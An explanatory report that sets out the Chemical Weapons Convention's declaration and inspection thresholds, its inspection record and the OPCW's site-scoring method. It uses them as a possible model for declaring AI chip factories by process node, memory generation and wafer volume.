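# Declaring chip plants by tier and quantity: the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model

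## Background: declaring chemical plants and chip plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, an arms control treaty that bans an entire class of weapons, entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only United Nations members outside it. The Convention is administered by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an intergovernmental body in The Hague. It also imposes duties on the civilian chemical industry, which vary with the chemicals a site makes and how much it makes in a year. Some advocates of an international agreement on artificial intelligence want governments to track the factories that make AI chips. The Convention is a working precedent for doing this while treating small plants differently from giant ones.

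### What the Convention bans, and why it reaches ordinary factories

In Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce or acquire chemical weapons (official English text on Likumi.lv, Latvia's legislation portal). Members that already had such weapons also had to destroy them, and in July 2023 the OPCW announced that all 72,304 declared tonnes of agent had been destroyed. The remaining task is mostly to keep anyone from making chemical weapons again, and for that the treaty has to deal with civilian industry.

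The reason lies in the definition of a chemical weapon. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a toxic chemical, or a precursor (an ingredient for making one), counts as a weapon unless it was developed, produced, stockpiled or used for a purpose that the Convention allows. The same chemical can therefore be lawful in one plant and a weapon in another, depending on what it is intended for. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of pen ink and also a precursor to mustard agents, according to PreventionWeb's *Chemical Warfare Agents*. Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, and drug and pesticide makers now use it in bulk. This dual-use problem extends to equipment, since some production lines for civilian chemicals could switch to making weapons or their precursors.

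The chemicals in a storage tank do not show whether their owner intends to make weapons from them. The treaty's drafters left civilian production of weapon ingredients legal and required governments to report on it. Banning the ingredients would have shut down a good deal of legitimate chemistry, and the treaty's preamble commits members to promoting free trade in chemicals. The chemicals of most concern, called scheduled chemicals, are on three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 holds substances with little or no use outside weapons. One criterion for this list is whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon (OPCW, 2019). Schedule 2 chemicals have small-scale civilian uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals have large-scale ones.

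A fourth group of plants matters a good deal for the comparison with chips. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's checks extend to plants making organic chemicals that are on none of the lists. The treaty calls such a plant an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). It may never have handled a dangerous precursor, but the treaty covers it because of what a plant of that kind could make. The annual quantities that trigger a reporting duty range from 100 grams for some Schedule 1 production to 200 tonnes for unlisted organic chemicals.

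The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2018) counts some 200 pages of detailed verification procedures in the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the treaty on biological weapons has no formal measures for checking compliance.

### Declaring a site and inspecting it

A declaration is a report that a state sends to the OPCW when it joins and updates every year after that. The state must submit the report, using information that companies supply. Every member has to set up an office called a National Authority. This office works with the country's industry to complete the declarations and get them to the OPCW on time, as The Trench's *The OPCW and the industry* describes. States usually declare by plant site, meaning the whole works at one location under one operator, which may include several plants. The declaration threshold is the annual quantity above which a state must report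 a site.

In a routine inspection, international inspectors visit a plant as part of the normal programme, without accusing the site or its government of anything. They tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and look for signs of production that the state has not reported. The stated aim, according to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015), is to promote confidence that all members are keeping their promise. A second quantity, the inspection threshold, determines which declared sites may receive these visits. It is usually higher than the declaration threshold, so sites that fall between the two must file declarations but do not receive routine inspections.

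Declarations and inspections depend on each other. The OPCW chooses sites for routine inspection from the declarations, so it cannot choose an undeclared site. Without inspections, it would have only a government's word that a declaration is accurate.

A site below both thresholds avoids routine declarations and inspections, but the treaty still applies to it. The ban has no minimum quantity, so making even a few grams of nerve agent for killing is unlawful. Under Article IX, any member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place in another member state, whether declared or not. OPCW's *Preventing the Re-Emergence of Chemical Weapons* describes these inspections as a way to resolve questions about possible non-compliance.

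### How factories make an AI processor

An AI processor such as Nvidia's H100 combines several chips, and its parts come from different plants, often in different countries.

The logic chip does the arithmetic. It is made in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern in, and repeat this layer by layer for weeks or months. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies. Each generation of the manufacturing process, called a process node, is named in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer process with smaller patterns, which fits more transistors into the same area. According to If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI, most AI chips come from versions of a single 5 nm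 process. Fabs with older equipment stay in business for decades, making trailing-edge chips (here, chips on 28 nm and older nodes) for cars, appliances and power supplies.

Node names once corresponded to a measurable feature of the transistor, but for many years they have been closer to trade names, so two companies' "7 nm" processes may differ in density or performance.

A logic chip is of little use for large AI models if data reaches it too slowly, so high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to it. HBM is a vertical stack of memory chips with thousands of connections running through and beneath them. Each generation (HBM2, HBM3, HBM4, with intermediate versions) is faster than the one before. An industry standards body publishes specifications for the main generations, so "HBM3" is more precisely defined than "7 nm". Memory fabs make these chips on their own process nodes, which do not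 correspond to those for logic.

The last big step is packaging. A packaging plant mounts the logic chip and the memory stacks side by side on a common base with very fine wiring. The finished unit then goes to testing and on to a server maker. Packaging used to be a cheap, minor step, but for AI processors it is demanding and is done in specialised plants. A country with logic chips and memory but no advanced packaging could not turn them into modern AI processors.

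Fabs measure their volume by the number of wafers they start each month, which does not by itself show how much computing power they produce. A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. The H100's logic die takes up roughly 814 square millimetres, so a wafer could hold at most 86 such dies, and losses at the edge and from defects reduce that number. The same wafer could instead hold up to about 700 phone processors of 100 square millimetres each, so a fab that reports 1,000 wafers per month has disclosed its size but very little about its contribution to AI.

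### Why an AI agreement might ask for declarations

Training the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of processors, which are physical objects and so harder to copy or hide than software. If governments ever agree to limit AI development, or just to be open with one another about it, they will want to know how much computing hardware exists, and the easiest place to count it is at the factories that make it. An inspector who knows how many AI processors left the factories can compare that figure with the number in known data centres and ask about any difference.

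If Anyone Builds It argues, in notes to a draft treaty on AI, that the supply chain is so narrow that outsiders could monitor it fairly easily and a cheater would struggle to build a secret copy. It adds that monitoring would disturb little else, because AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The notes treat chip factories more strictly than chips because a processor is typically useful for only a few years, while a plant goes on producing, so a state could join a treaty, build up an industry and then leave. Even under a total ban on new AI chips, somebody would have to check that the remaining fabs were making other things. These arguments come from people who want a very restrictive treaty, but a looser agreement, such as one that capped the size of data centres, would also need a count.

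As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force requires states to declare their chip plants. The joint terms of the US-China dialogue on AI, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), cover an exchange of views and a channel for incidents. President Trump announced "joint guardrails" in November but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

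If states wanted fab declarations, could they base them on process node, memory generation and volume, as declarations for chemical sites are based on schedule and tonnage?

The fit is imperfect. A schedule lists products, whereas a process node describes a plant's equipment, and the same five-nanometre line can switch from phone processors to AI processors within months. Such a fab resembles a plant that makes unlisted organic chemicals, which the Convention covers because of what it could make. Classifying by memory generation is closer to a schedule, because HBM is itself a product and a large share of it goes into AI processors. A list for fabs would also need regular revision. Thiodiglycol's formula will not change, but the node and memory that distinguish an AI processor today may be commonplace in ten years, and according to the notes to the draft treaty, their way of recognising AI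 chips holds only "as a snapshot".

A volume threshold might be safer for chips than for chemicals, because a few kilograms of nerve agent can kill a great many people, while a few hundred processors are too few to train a leading AI model. But processors accumulate. A plant that stays just below an annual limit for four years will have shipped nearly four times that limit, and much of that hardware will still be running.

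### The two burdens

Companies and governments would feel such a system as paperwork and as inspectors on site, and these are quite different things to be spared.

Each site has little paperwork, but many sites have to do it, even some that turn out to have nothing to declare. A chemical company must check whether its products are on a schedule to know whether it is exempt, which is hard because many entries cover whole families of molecules. One such entry in Schedule 2 covers the commercial flame retardant Amgard 1045. Many firms use software to run the check. A fab would find it easier to work out what to declare, because it knows its own node and wafer starts. Its managers would worry more about who could read the figures, because customers and competitors could learn a lot from them.

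On-site inspections are rarer and more intrusive. In 1993, before the Convention took effect, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) examined the fear that inspections would enable industrial espionage. It found an unavoidable trade-off between collecting enough information to verify compliance and protecting trade secrets, but concluded that companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance. National governments have since built such preparation into their procedures. In the guide from India's National Authority for the Convention, for instance, the officials who escort an inspection team are responsible for protecting the facility's confidential information. Chipmakers would probably press for confidentiality at least as hard as chemical companies, because much of a fab's value lies in secret process settings.

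Relief from one or both burdens would appeal most to those with little to do with AI, such as a company making car chips on a 90 nm line, a university with a small research fab, or a government that would otherwise need an office to report on its only two chip plants, both old. The international inspectorate would also benefit, because its staff could spend more of their time at plants capable of making AI processors. States that distrust their rivals would resist, because a rival could make AI chips at any exempt plant without having to report them.

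## The treaty text: four regimes and their quantity thresholds

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets how much a civilian plant can make before its government must report to other members, and how much more before inspectors can visit. The rules are in Parts VI to IX of the treaty's Verification Annex, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has the full text. Part VI covers Schedule 1, Part VII Schedule 2, Part VIII Schedule 3, and Part IX other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). Part IX also has a special rule for PSF chemicals, which are unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements common in chemical weapons.

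Each threshold in the table is an annual quantity, and the duty begins once a site exceeds it.

| Regime | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold | Minimum notice | Maximum length of visit | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: single small-scale facility | Any amount | Any amount | None fixed | None fixed | Depends on risk |
| Schedule 1: one facility for protective purposes (up to 10 kg) | Any amount | Any amount | None fixed | None fixed | Depends on risk |
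| Schedule 1: research, medical or pharmaceutical facility (up to 10 kg) | 100 g | 100 g | None fixed | None fixed | Depends on risk |
| Schedule 2A, chemical marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours | At most 2 a year per site |
| Schedule 2A, other chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours | At most 2 a year per site |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours | At most 2 a year per site |
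| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | At most 2 a year per site, within a national cap |
| OCPF: all unlisted organic chemicals together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | At most 2 a year per site, within a national cap |
| OCPF: a single PSF chemical | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | At most 2 a year per site, within a national cap |

The highest numerical declaration threshold is two million times the lowest, and the inspection terms loosen as the quantities rise. A plant handling Schedule 2 chemicals may get two days' warning and a four-day inspection, while a plant making unlisted chemicals gets five days' warning and a one-day inspection. The two-visit limits apply only to routine inspections, not to challenge inspections.

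### Schedule 1: a ban with small exceptions

Part VI prohibits Schedule 1 chemicals, with exceptions, because they have little or no use outside weapons. A state may make them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, where "protective" means work on defences such as masks and detectors. It may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and acquire no more than 1 tonne in a year. These limits apply to the whole country, however many laboratories it has.

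Production must normally take place at one site, which Part VI calls the single small-scale facility. Its production lines must not be set up for continuous operation, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. An inspector can check a vessel's size on the spot but has to work through records to check a year's output. Small batch vessels also make it hard to raise output quickly. Parts VII to IX do not restrict equipment in this way.

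Part VI allows one additional facility to make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and others to make between 100 grams and 10 kg a year each for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. The state must approve each facility. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year are exempt from declaration and inspection unless the work is for protective purposes. For example, a hospital laboratory that makes 50 grams of a nitrogen mustard for cancer research has nothing to declare, but a defence laboratory that makes the same amount for protective purposes must declare it.

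Part VI requires the state to send a detailed technical description of any new facility it covers 180 days before work starts, then a report on each past year and a forecast for each coming one. Inspectors visit the facility and may leave monitoring instruments in place. The number and length of visits depend on the risk that the facility poses, under an individual agreement between the state and the OPCW. Part VI sets no notice period for visits, though India's National Authority CWC tells its Schedule 1 sites to expect at least 24 hours' notice.

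A state must normally notify the OPCW 30 days before it transfers any Schedule 1 chemical to another member. For medical or diagnostic transfers of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, the state may give notice at the time of transfer.

### Schedule 2: inspection at ten times the declaration threshold

Part VII divides Schedule 2 into toxic chemicals (part A) and ingredients for making weapons (part B). The lowest thresholds are 1 kg for BZ, an incapacitating agent, and 100 kg for PFIB, a highly toxic gas, according to the US rules published by BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that handles chemical declarations. Thiodiglycol, the pen-ink ingredient and mustard precursor, is in part B and has a threshold of 1 tonne.

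In all three groups the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold. Guidance from the UK government (2025) describes the declaration quantities as one-tenth of the "verification levels" at which the OPCW may inspect. A plant that uses 4 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year therefore must be declared but is not routinely inspected.

Schedule 2 thresholds apply to plants that produce, process or consume a chemical. Processing means a physical step such as mixing or purifying, and consuming means converting the chemical into another one by a reaction. A factory that buys thiodiglycol and blends it into ink is processing it, so the factory may have to declare even though it has never made any. Members have agreed that repackaging a Schedule 2 chemical is not processing, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013, revised 2022), so warehouses and distributors do not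 have to declare chemicals they only repackage. Schedule 3 thresholds apply only to production.

A site above the inspection threshold should receive its first visit within a year of its first declaration. During that visit, inspectors assess how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores, how much it could make and how easily someone could convert it to weapons work, and this assessment guides how often they return. The threshold determines only whether a site is eligible for inspection, so inspectors may visit two sites with the same tonnage at different intervals.

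### Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals

Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk, and Part VIII sets much higher thresholds for them. A state must declare a site that makes more than 30 tonnes of one in a year. BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals* specifies that the threshold applies to "any single Schedule 3 chemical", so a site could make 25 tonnes each of eight such chemicals, 200 tonnes in all, without passing it. Inspectors may visit once production passes 200 tonnes, but only chemicals above the 30-tonne threshold count towards that total.

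Part IX extends to plants that handle no scheduled chemicals. It applies to "discrete organic chemicals", which FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines as every identifiable carbon compound except carbon's oxides, its sulfides and metal carbonates. A site that synthesises more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals in a year, counting all unscheduled ones together, must appear on its state's list and is open to inspection at the same threshold.

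PSF chemicals have a lower declaration threshold, 30 tonnes of a single chemical, because a plant that can handle phosphorus or fluorine chemistry is closer to one that could make nerve agent. Inspection begins at 200 tonnes. This inspection threshold adds no sites, because PSF chemicals also count towards the general threshold of 200 tonnes for all unlisted organic chemicals at a site. A site making between 30 and 200 tonnes of a PSF chemical avoids inspection only if its total output of unlisted organic chemicals is 200 tonnes or less. A plant making 100 tonnes of a sulfur compound and 150 tonnes of ordinary solvents is open to inspection because its total is 250 tonnes.

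Part IX excludes sites that make only hydrocarbons or only explosives. Without the first exclusion, the list would include many oil refineries, since they make organic chemicals in enormous volumes. Equipment built to run one hydrocarbon stream continuously is also poorly suited to making small batches of toxic material, though Part IX gives no reason for the exclusion. Because the exclusion depends on the word "exclusively", a refinery that adds a line for a different organic product can lose it.

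Inspectors have fewer rights at Schedule 3 and OCPF sites than at Schedule 2 sites. A Schedule 2 site (Part VII) has to provide relevant records, and the team takes samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. At Schedule 3 and OCPF sites (Parts VIII and IX), the team sees records only if it and the host state agree that this would help, and sampling is optional. At an OCPF site the state may also manage access to the production plants themselves, for instance by covering equipment that is a trade secret. The inspections differ less in their aims, since at all three types of site the team compares the site with its declaration and looks for Schedule 1 chemicals that should not be there.

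### How the treaty counts a site's output

The OPCW handbook applies the 200-tonne OCPF threshold to a plant site's total production, not to each plant within it, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by dividing production among several buildings on one site. It might avoid the threshold by dividing production among several sites with separate management, because each site would have its own total.

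The tests also cover different periods. A Schedule 2 site must declare if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to in the coming year, and the inspection threshold works the same way. For Schedule 3 the test covers the previous year and the coming one, and for OCPFs only the previous year. A likely reason for the longer Schedule 2 period is that many specialised chemicals come from multipurpose plants, which may make a large batch one year and none the next. With a one-year test, such a plant would drop out of the system between batches even though it still had the equipment and expertise. The drawback is that a firm that has left the business for good stays eligible for inspection for up to three years.

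Unlisted chemicals raise the opposite problem, because a site may close or cut production before its government files the next report. BIS offers a form for American sites that fell below the OCPF thresholds during 2026. If a site submits it, US officials tell the OPCW about the change so that inspectors do not visit in the first three months of 2027, before the OPCW receives the new declaration.

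The Convention left members to decide how dilute a chemical in a mixture must be to be exempt from declaration. According to the OPCW handbook, they agreed that mixtures with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2B or Schedule 3 chemical need no declaration. For Schedule 2A chemicals the limit is 1 per cent, but mixtures with between 1 and 10 per cent are also exempt if the annual amount of the chemical stays below the inspection threshold, which is 10 kg for an asterisked chemical and 1 tonne for the rest. Unlisted organic chemicals have no concentration limit.

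When a mixture does count, the state reports only the weight of the scheduled chemical in it. In the handbook's example, a plant that consumes 12 tonnes of a 65 per cent solution declares 7.80 tonnes.

### What governments report, and who sees it

Each state reports on the past year within 90 days of its end. For Schedules 2 and 3, it must also declare planned activity at least 60 days before the new year begins, and any further activity at least five days before it starts. Advance declarations allow the OPCW to time a visit for when the plant is running. Because they are required, an undeclared production run above the threshold is a breach whatever its purpose. States do not have to declare planned production at OCPFs, so the OPCW learns about it only afterwards.

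The treaty requires less detail about less dangerous chemicals. For Schedule 2 chemicals, a state declares actual totals to three significant figures, along with the plant's capacity and the purpose of the activity. For Schedule 3 chemicals, it only has to choose one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or above 100,000.

OCPF sites fall into three ranges, divided at 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes, and their entries do not have to name the chemicals. PSF plants have four ranges, with an extra division at 200 tonnes. The drafters ended the lowest Schedule 3 range and the lowest PSF range at 200 tonnes so that an entry in any higher range shows that the site is open to inspection. A site with entries only in the lowest range may still be open to inspection. For example, a site that makes 150 tonnes each of two Schedule 3 chemicals reports the lowest range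 for both, although its total of 300 tonnes is above the inspection threshold. The ranges also protect companies, since a competitor who obtained the form would learn little about their sales.

Other governments see even less. Any member may ask the OPCW's staff, known as the Technical Secretariat, for the list of declared sites. The list gives names, addresses and main activities, and for scheduled chemicals it also names the substances. The Annex does not include current production quantities or ranges on the list, so members rely on the Secretariat to check those figures.

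If an error or gap in a declaration prevents the Secretariat from telling whether a site is open to inspection, it asks the state for clarification and sends a reminder after 60 days. If the state has not responded after 90 days, the Secretariat reports the case to the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body.

Each government also reports national totals, which the treaty calls aggregate national data. These show how much of each Schedule 2 chemical the country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and how much of each Schedule 3 chemical it produced, imported and exported. The government breaks the trade figures down by partner country, so the OPCW can compare one state's exports with another's recorded imports.

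These totals can reveal activity that site declarations miss. Suppose that 40 workshops each use 0.9 tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical. None reaches the 1-tonne threshold, so none appears in a site declaration. The OPCW would still learn from the national total that the country used 36 tonnes, but not where. In 2002 members applied the ordinary declaration thresholds to the national totals, to spare governments from reporting a few grams imported for research. The handbook notes that the guidelines let each state choose how to collect the data. A state still needs some way to learn about small users, so a workshop that is exempt internationally may have to answer questions from its own government. Part IX requires no national totals for unlisted chemicals, so small producers of those can go entirely unreported.

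### The cap on inspections

The annual limit on inspections of a state's Schedule 3 and OCPF sites combined is three plus 5 per cent of the number of such sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A state reaches that maximum at 340 declared sites.

| Declared Schedule 3 and OCPF sites | Three plus 5 per cent | Most inspections allowed in a year | Inspections per 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
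| 10 | 3.5 | 3 | 30 |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,500 | 78 | 20 | 1.3 |

If inspectors used the full allowance and never repeated a visit, they would take four years to inspect every site in the smallest of these industries, 13 years in the state with 100 sites, and 75 years in the largest. The cap protects large chemical industries most, and a modest plant is more likely to be inspected if it is in a country with few others. The cap does remove one motive for hiding plants, because a state that already has 340 declared sites can add another thousand without receiving any extra inspections.

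The Secretariat chooses these sites by weighted random selection. The weights account for fair geographical distribution and what the Secretariat knows about the site and its activities. For OCPFs, Part IX adds a third weight for proposals from member states. The OPCW does not have to carry out as many inspections as the cap allows, and the actual number depends on its budget. Schedule 2 inspections do not count towards the cap.

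### Three invented plants

An ink factory blended 12 tonnes of pure thiodiglycol in 2024, then changed its recipe and used 0.8 tonnes in 2025 and again in 2026. It expects to use the same amount in 2027. It also buys 20 tonnes a year of a solution that is 20 per cent thiodiglycol. The 4 tonnes of the chemical in this solution do not count, because the concentration is below the 30 per cent limit for mixtures. Although the factory now uses less than 1 tonne of the pure chemical a year, the declaration threshold, its government must still declare it in 2027, and inspectors may visit. This is because the 12 tonnes used in 2024 exceed both the declaration and inspection thresholds and are still within the three-year period. In 2028 the period will cover 2025 to 2027, and neither requirement will apply if the factory keeps to its plan.

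The second plant makes pesticides. In a year it produces 150 tonnes of phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, along with 90 tonnes of an unlisted phosphorus compound (a PSF chemical) and 60 tonnes of other unlisted organic chemicals. The government has to declare the plant under Part VIII for the phosgene and under Part IX for the PSF chemical, because each exceeds 30 tonnes. But inspectors cannot make a routine visit unless the phosgene or the unlisted total exceeds 200 tonnes, and each is only 150. The treaty does not add the two together, although the site makes 300 tonnes of relevant chemicals in all. If the company makes another 60 tonnes of any unlisted organic chemical, even a harmless solvent, the unlisted total rises to 210 tonnes and the site enters the draw for inspection.

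The last is an oil refinery that makes 500,000 tonnes of hydrocarbons a year and nothing else. It is far larger than the other two but has no duties under these Parts. Then it installs a unit that makes 250 tonnes of isopropyl alcohol. The alcohol contains oxygen, so it is not a hydrocarbon, and the refinery no longer makes only hydrocarbons. The alcohol alone exceeds the 200-tonne threshold. The government must put the refinery on its next list, and inspectors may visit it.

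### Where the numbers came from

Parts VI to IX state these quantities without giving reasons, so the reasons have to be inferred from the pattern of the numbers and from earlier drafts.

One tonne is the national ceiling for Schedule 1 chemicals and the inspection threshold for most Schedule 2A chemicals. It also appears in the definition of a chemical weapons production facility, which members had to declare and then destroy or convert. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), which the chairman of the negotiations circulated in June 1992, excluded from that definition any facility with the capacity to make less than 1 tonne of the relevant chemicals. It also excluded plants where such a chemical was an unavoidable by-product making up no more than 3 per cent of output, provided that the plants were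 open to declaration and inspection. The Conference's August draft kept both exclusions. The negotiators may have thought that a plant able to make less than about a tonne could not support a military arsenal.

That reasoning cannot explain the figures for Schedule 3. A plant can make 190 tonnes a year of phosgene, a gas that armies have used in war, and still be exempt from routine inspection. A more plausible explanation is that the drafters based these thresholds on how much industry makes and how many plants an inspectorate could handle. Factories make so much phosgene that a 1-tonne threshold would have covered a great many sites with no connection to weapons. A company worried about its trade secrets would also favour the ranges, the one-day visits and the need for consent before inspectors see records.

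The ban has no threshold, but it does include a test of quantity that sets no fixed number. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production*, even a toxic chemical meant for a permitted purpose counts as a weapon if its type or quantity does not fit that purpose. This test applies to exempt laboratories as well as declared plants.

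The drafters left some rules open to change. They delayed OCPF inspections until the fourth year after the treaty took effect, giving members time to study experience with the other regimes and decide otherwise if they wished. They also required a later conference to re-examine Part IX. Members agreed on the 30 per cent limit for mixtures only in 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, and on the present limits for Schedule 2A chemicals only in December 2009.

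## The inspection record since 1997: who is declared and who is visited

By the end of 2024, governments had declared 5,502 sites under the Convention's rules for industry. Of these, 5,072 were open to routine inspection, and inspectors carried out 200 inspections that year. The counts below come from OPCW (2025). The chance of a visit is the number of inspections divided by the number of sites open to inspection, and an inspector day is one inspector working for one day.

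| Category | Declared sites | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Chance of a visit | Inspector days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 2.7% | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3.1% | 8 |
| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 3.9% | 11 |

At these rates, inspectors would visit a Schedule 2 site about every five and a half years and an OCPF about every 32 years. Schedule 2 sites make up less than 5 per cent of those open to inspection but take up a third of the inspector days spent on industry. The tiers therefore direct effort towards the more dangerous chemicals.

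Half of the declared Schedule 2 sites, 228 of 457, fall below the inspection threshold, but only 26 of the 400 Schedule 3 sites and 176 of the 4,617 OCPFs do. For OCPFs, the declaration and inspection thresholds are almost the same. For Schedule 3 they are further apart, at 30 and 200 tonnes, but few plants fall between them. Negotiators of an agreement on fabs could make the same mistake if they chose round numbers without first checking how many fabs lay between them.

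The declared sites are in 80 of the 193 member states. The other 113 have declared none, so the industry rules require little of them beyond keeping a National Authority and reporting trade in scheduled chemicals.

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019 and about 80 a year during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, and the number had recovered only to 200 by 2024. The annual budget sets both the total and the split between categories. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015), a set of slides for diplomats, gives the split for 2015: 11 inspections for Schedule 1, 42 for Schedule 2, 19 for Schedule 3 and 169 for OCPFs. The Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 figures were the same in 2024, so all 41 of the lost inspections came from Schedule 3 and OCPFs, where sites were already least likely to be visited.

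### Why tonnage ranked unlisted plants badly

With more than 4,000 OCPFs open to inspection and fewer than 200 visits a year, the OPCW had to choose among them. The 200-tonne threshold didn't narrow the choice, because nearly every declared site had passed it. Ranking the sites by output would have sent inspectors to the wrong plants. The largest producers tend to make one bulk chemical on equipment built for it. A pesticide maker with a tenth of the output may have several small production lines that it reconfigures every few months, and its staff may already work with phosphorus and fluorine.

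The Technical Secretariat therefore developed a relevance score in 2000, called A14. A revised version, A15, has been in use since the selection for 2012. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) gives the formula:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

N is the number of plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals. M is 3 for sites that make 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year and 1 for sites that make less or more. G is 1, 3 or 7 depending on the type of product, with 7 for groups that include pharmaceuticals and pesticides. P is 7 if at least one plant makes a PSF chemical and 1 if none does. A lowers the score of a site that inspectors have visited in the past ten years. It is 0.2 two years after a visit and 0.5 after five years.

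Three invented sites, none of them ever inspected, show how far the score departs from tonnage.

| Site | N^1.5 | M | G | P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plant making 50,000 tonnes of an alcohol | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One plant making 300 tonnes of a phosphorus pesticide | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| Four plants making 3,000 tonnes of pesticides, some with phosphorus | 8 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1,176 |

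The smallest producer scores 49 times as high as the largest. Tonnage can change a score by a factor of three at most, while product type and PSF chemistry can each change it by a factor of seven. The OPCW based the product weights on what its inspectors had found on earlier visits. It does not explain the tonnage weights, but they are consistent with the idea that mid-sized output often comes from flexible equipment.

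For chips, wafers per month would replace tonnage, and process node, memory generation and access to advanced packaging would replace G and P. OPCW members asked for better targeting in 2011 on condition that they would not have to declare anything new, so the Secretariat could base its formula only on what the forms already contained. Governments negotiating over fabs would do well to decide which features matter before they agree on the declaration form.

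### From drawing states to scoring sites

OCPF inspections began in 2000. Gulay and Forman write that the OPCW at first drew a state at random, with equal probability for each state, and then drew a site within it. A country's only site was therefore 1,000 times as likely to be inspected as any given site in a country with 1,000 sites. This method protected big chemical industries and heavily burdened countries with one or two plants, whatever those plants made.

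In 2007 the Director-General introduced a single draw, which the OPCW used for inspections from 2008 to 2011. A site's chance of being drawn now depended on how many sites its state had declared and on its A14 score. All the sites that inspectors had not yet visited went into one pool, and the OPCW set aside 5 per cent of OCPF inspections for return visits to the others. In 2008 a conference reviewing the treaty called for more inspections at the most relevant sites, and in 2010 the Executive Council agreed that the selection system needed to provide them.

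Under the 2011 method, the Secretariat divides each state's unvisited sites into thirds by score each year. The top thirds from all states form pool A, the middle thirds pool B and the bottom thirds pool C. Sites that have already had a visit stay in a separate pool, D. The plan was to draw 85 per cent of first visits from pool A, 10 per cent from B and 5 per cent from C. The OPCW kept some visits for the lower pools so that no operator could rule out a visit.

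Within each pool, half of a site's chance of selection comes from geography and half from relevance. For the geographical half, a state receives one point plus half the square root of its number of sites in the pool, and its sites share those points equally. For the relevance half, a state receives one point plus half the square root of its sites' combined scores, and its sites share those points in proportion to their scores.

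### What the score has changed

The pools separate sites by relevance. The median scores for 2021 were 47 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022), and roughly 70 per cent of all inspections came from pool A. That share is below 85 per cent because the OPCW reserves some inspections for sites it has inspected before. Of the 162 OCPF inspections planned for 2021, 27 were repeats. If 85 per cent of the other 135 came from pool A, that would be about 115 inspections, or 71 per cent of the total.

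The following year's report, the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), put the median for pool A at 55 and left the other two unchanged. Sites scoring 100 or more were 22 per cent of those open to inspection and received 40 per cent of the visits planned for 2022. Such a site was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to be chosen as one with a lower score. This is a real improvement on an even draw, but short of what the OPCW expected in 2011, when it projected that 54 per cent of visits would go to sites in this group. (Both performance reports analyse the sites selected, because the pandemic prevented many of the visits.)

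Within a pool, a site's score hardly affects its chance of being chosen. In pool A, the top pool, the least relevant sites were chosen at a higher rate for 2022 than the middling ones. Sites scoring under 10 were 14 per cent of those available and 25 per cent of those chosen, while sites scoring between 10 and 100 were 49 per cent of those available and 33 per cent of those chosen.

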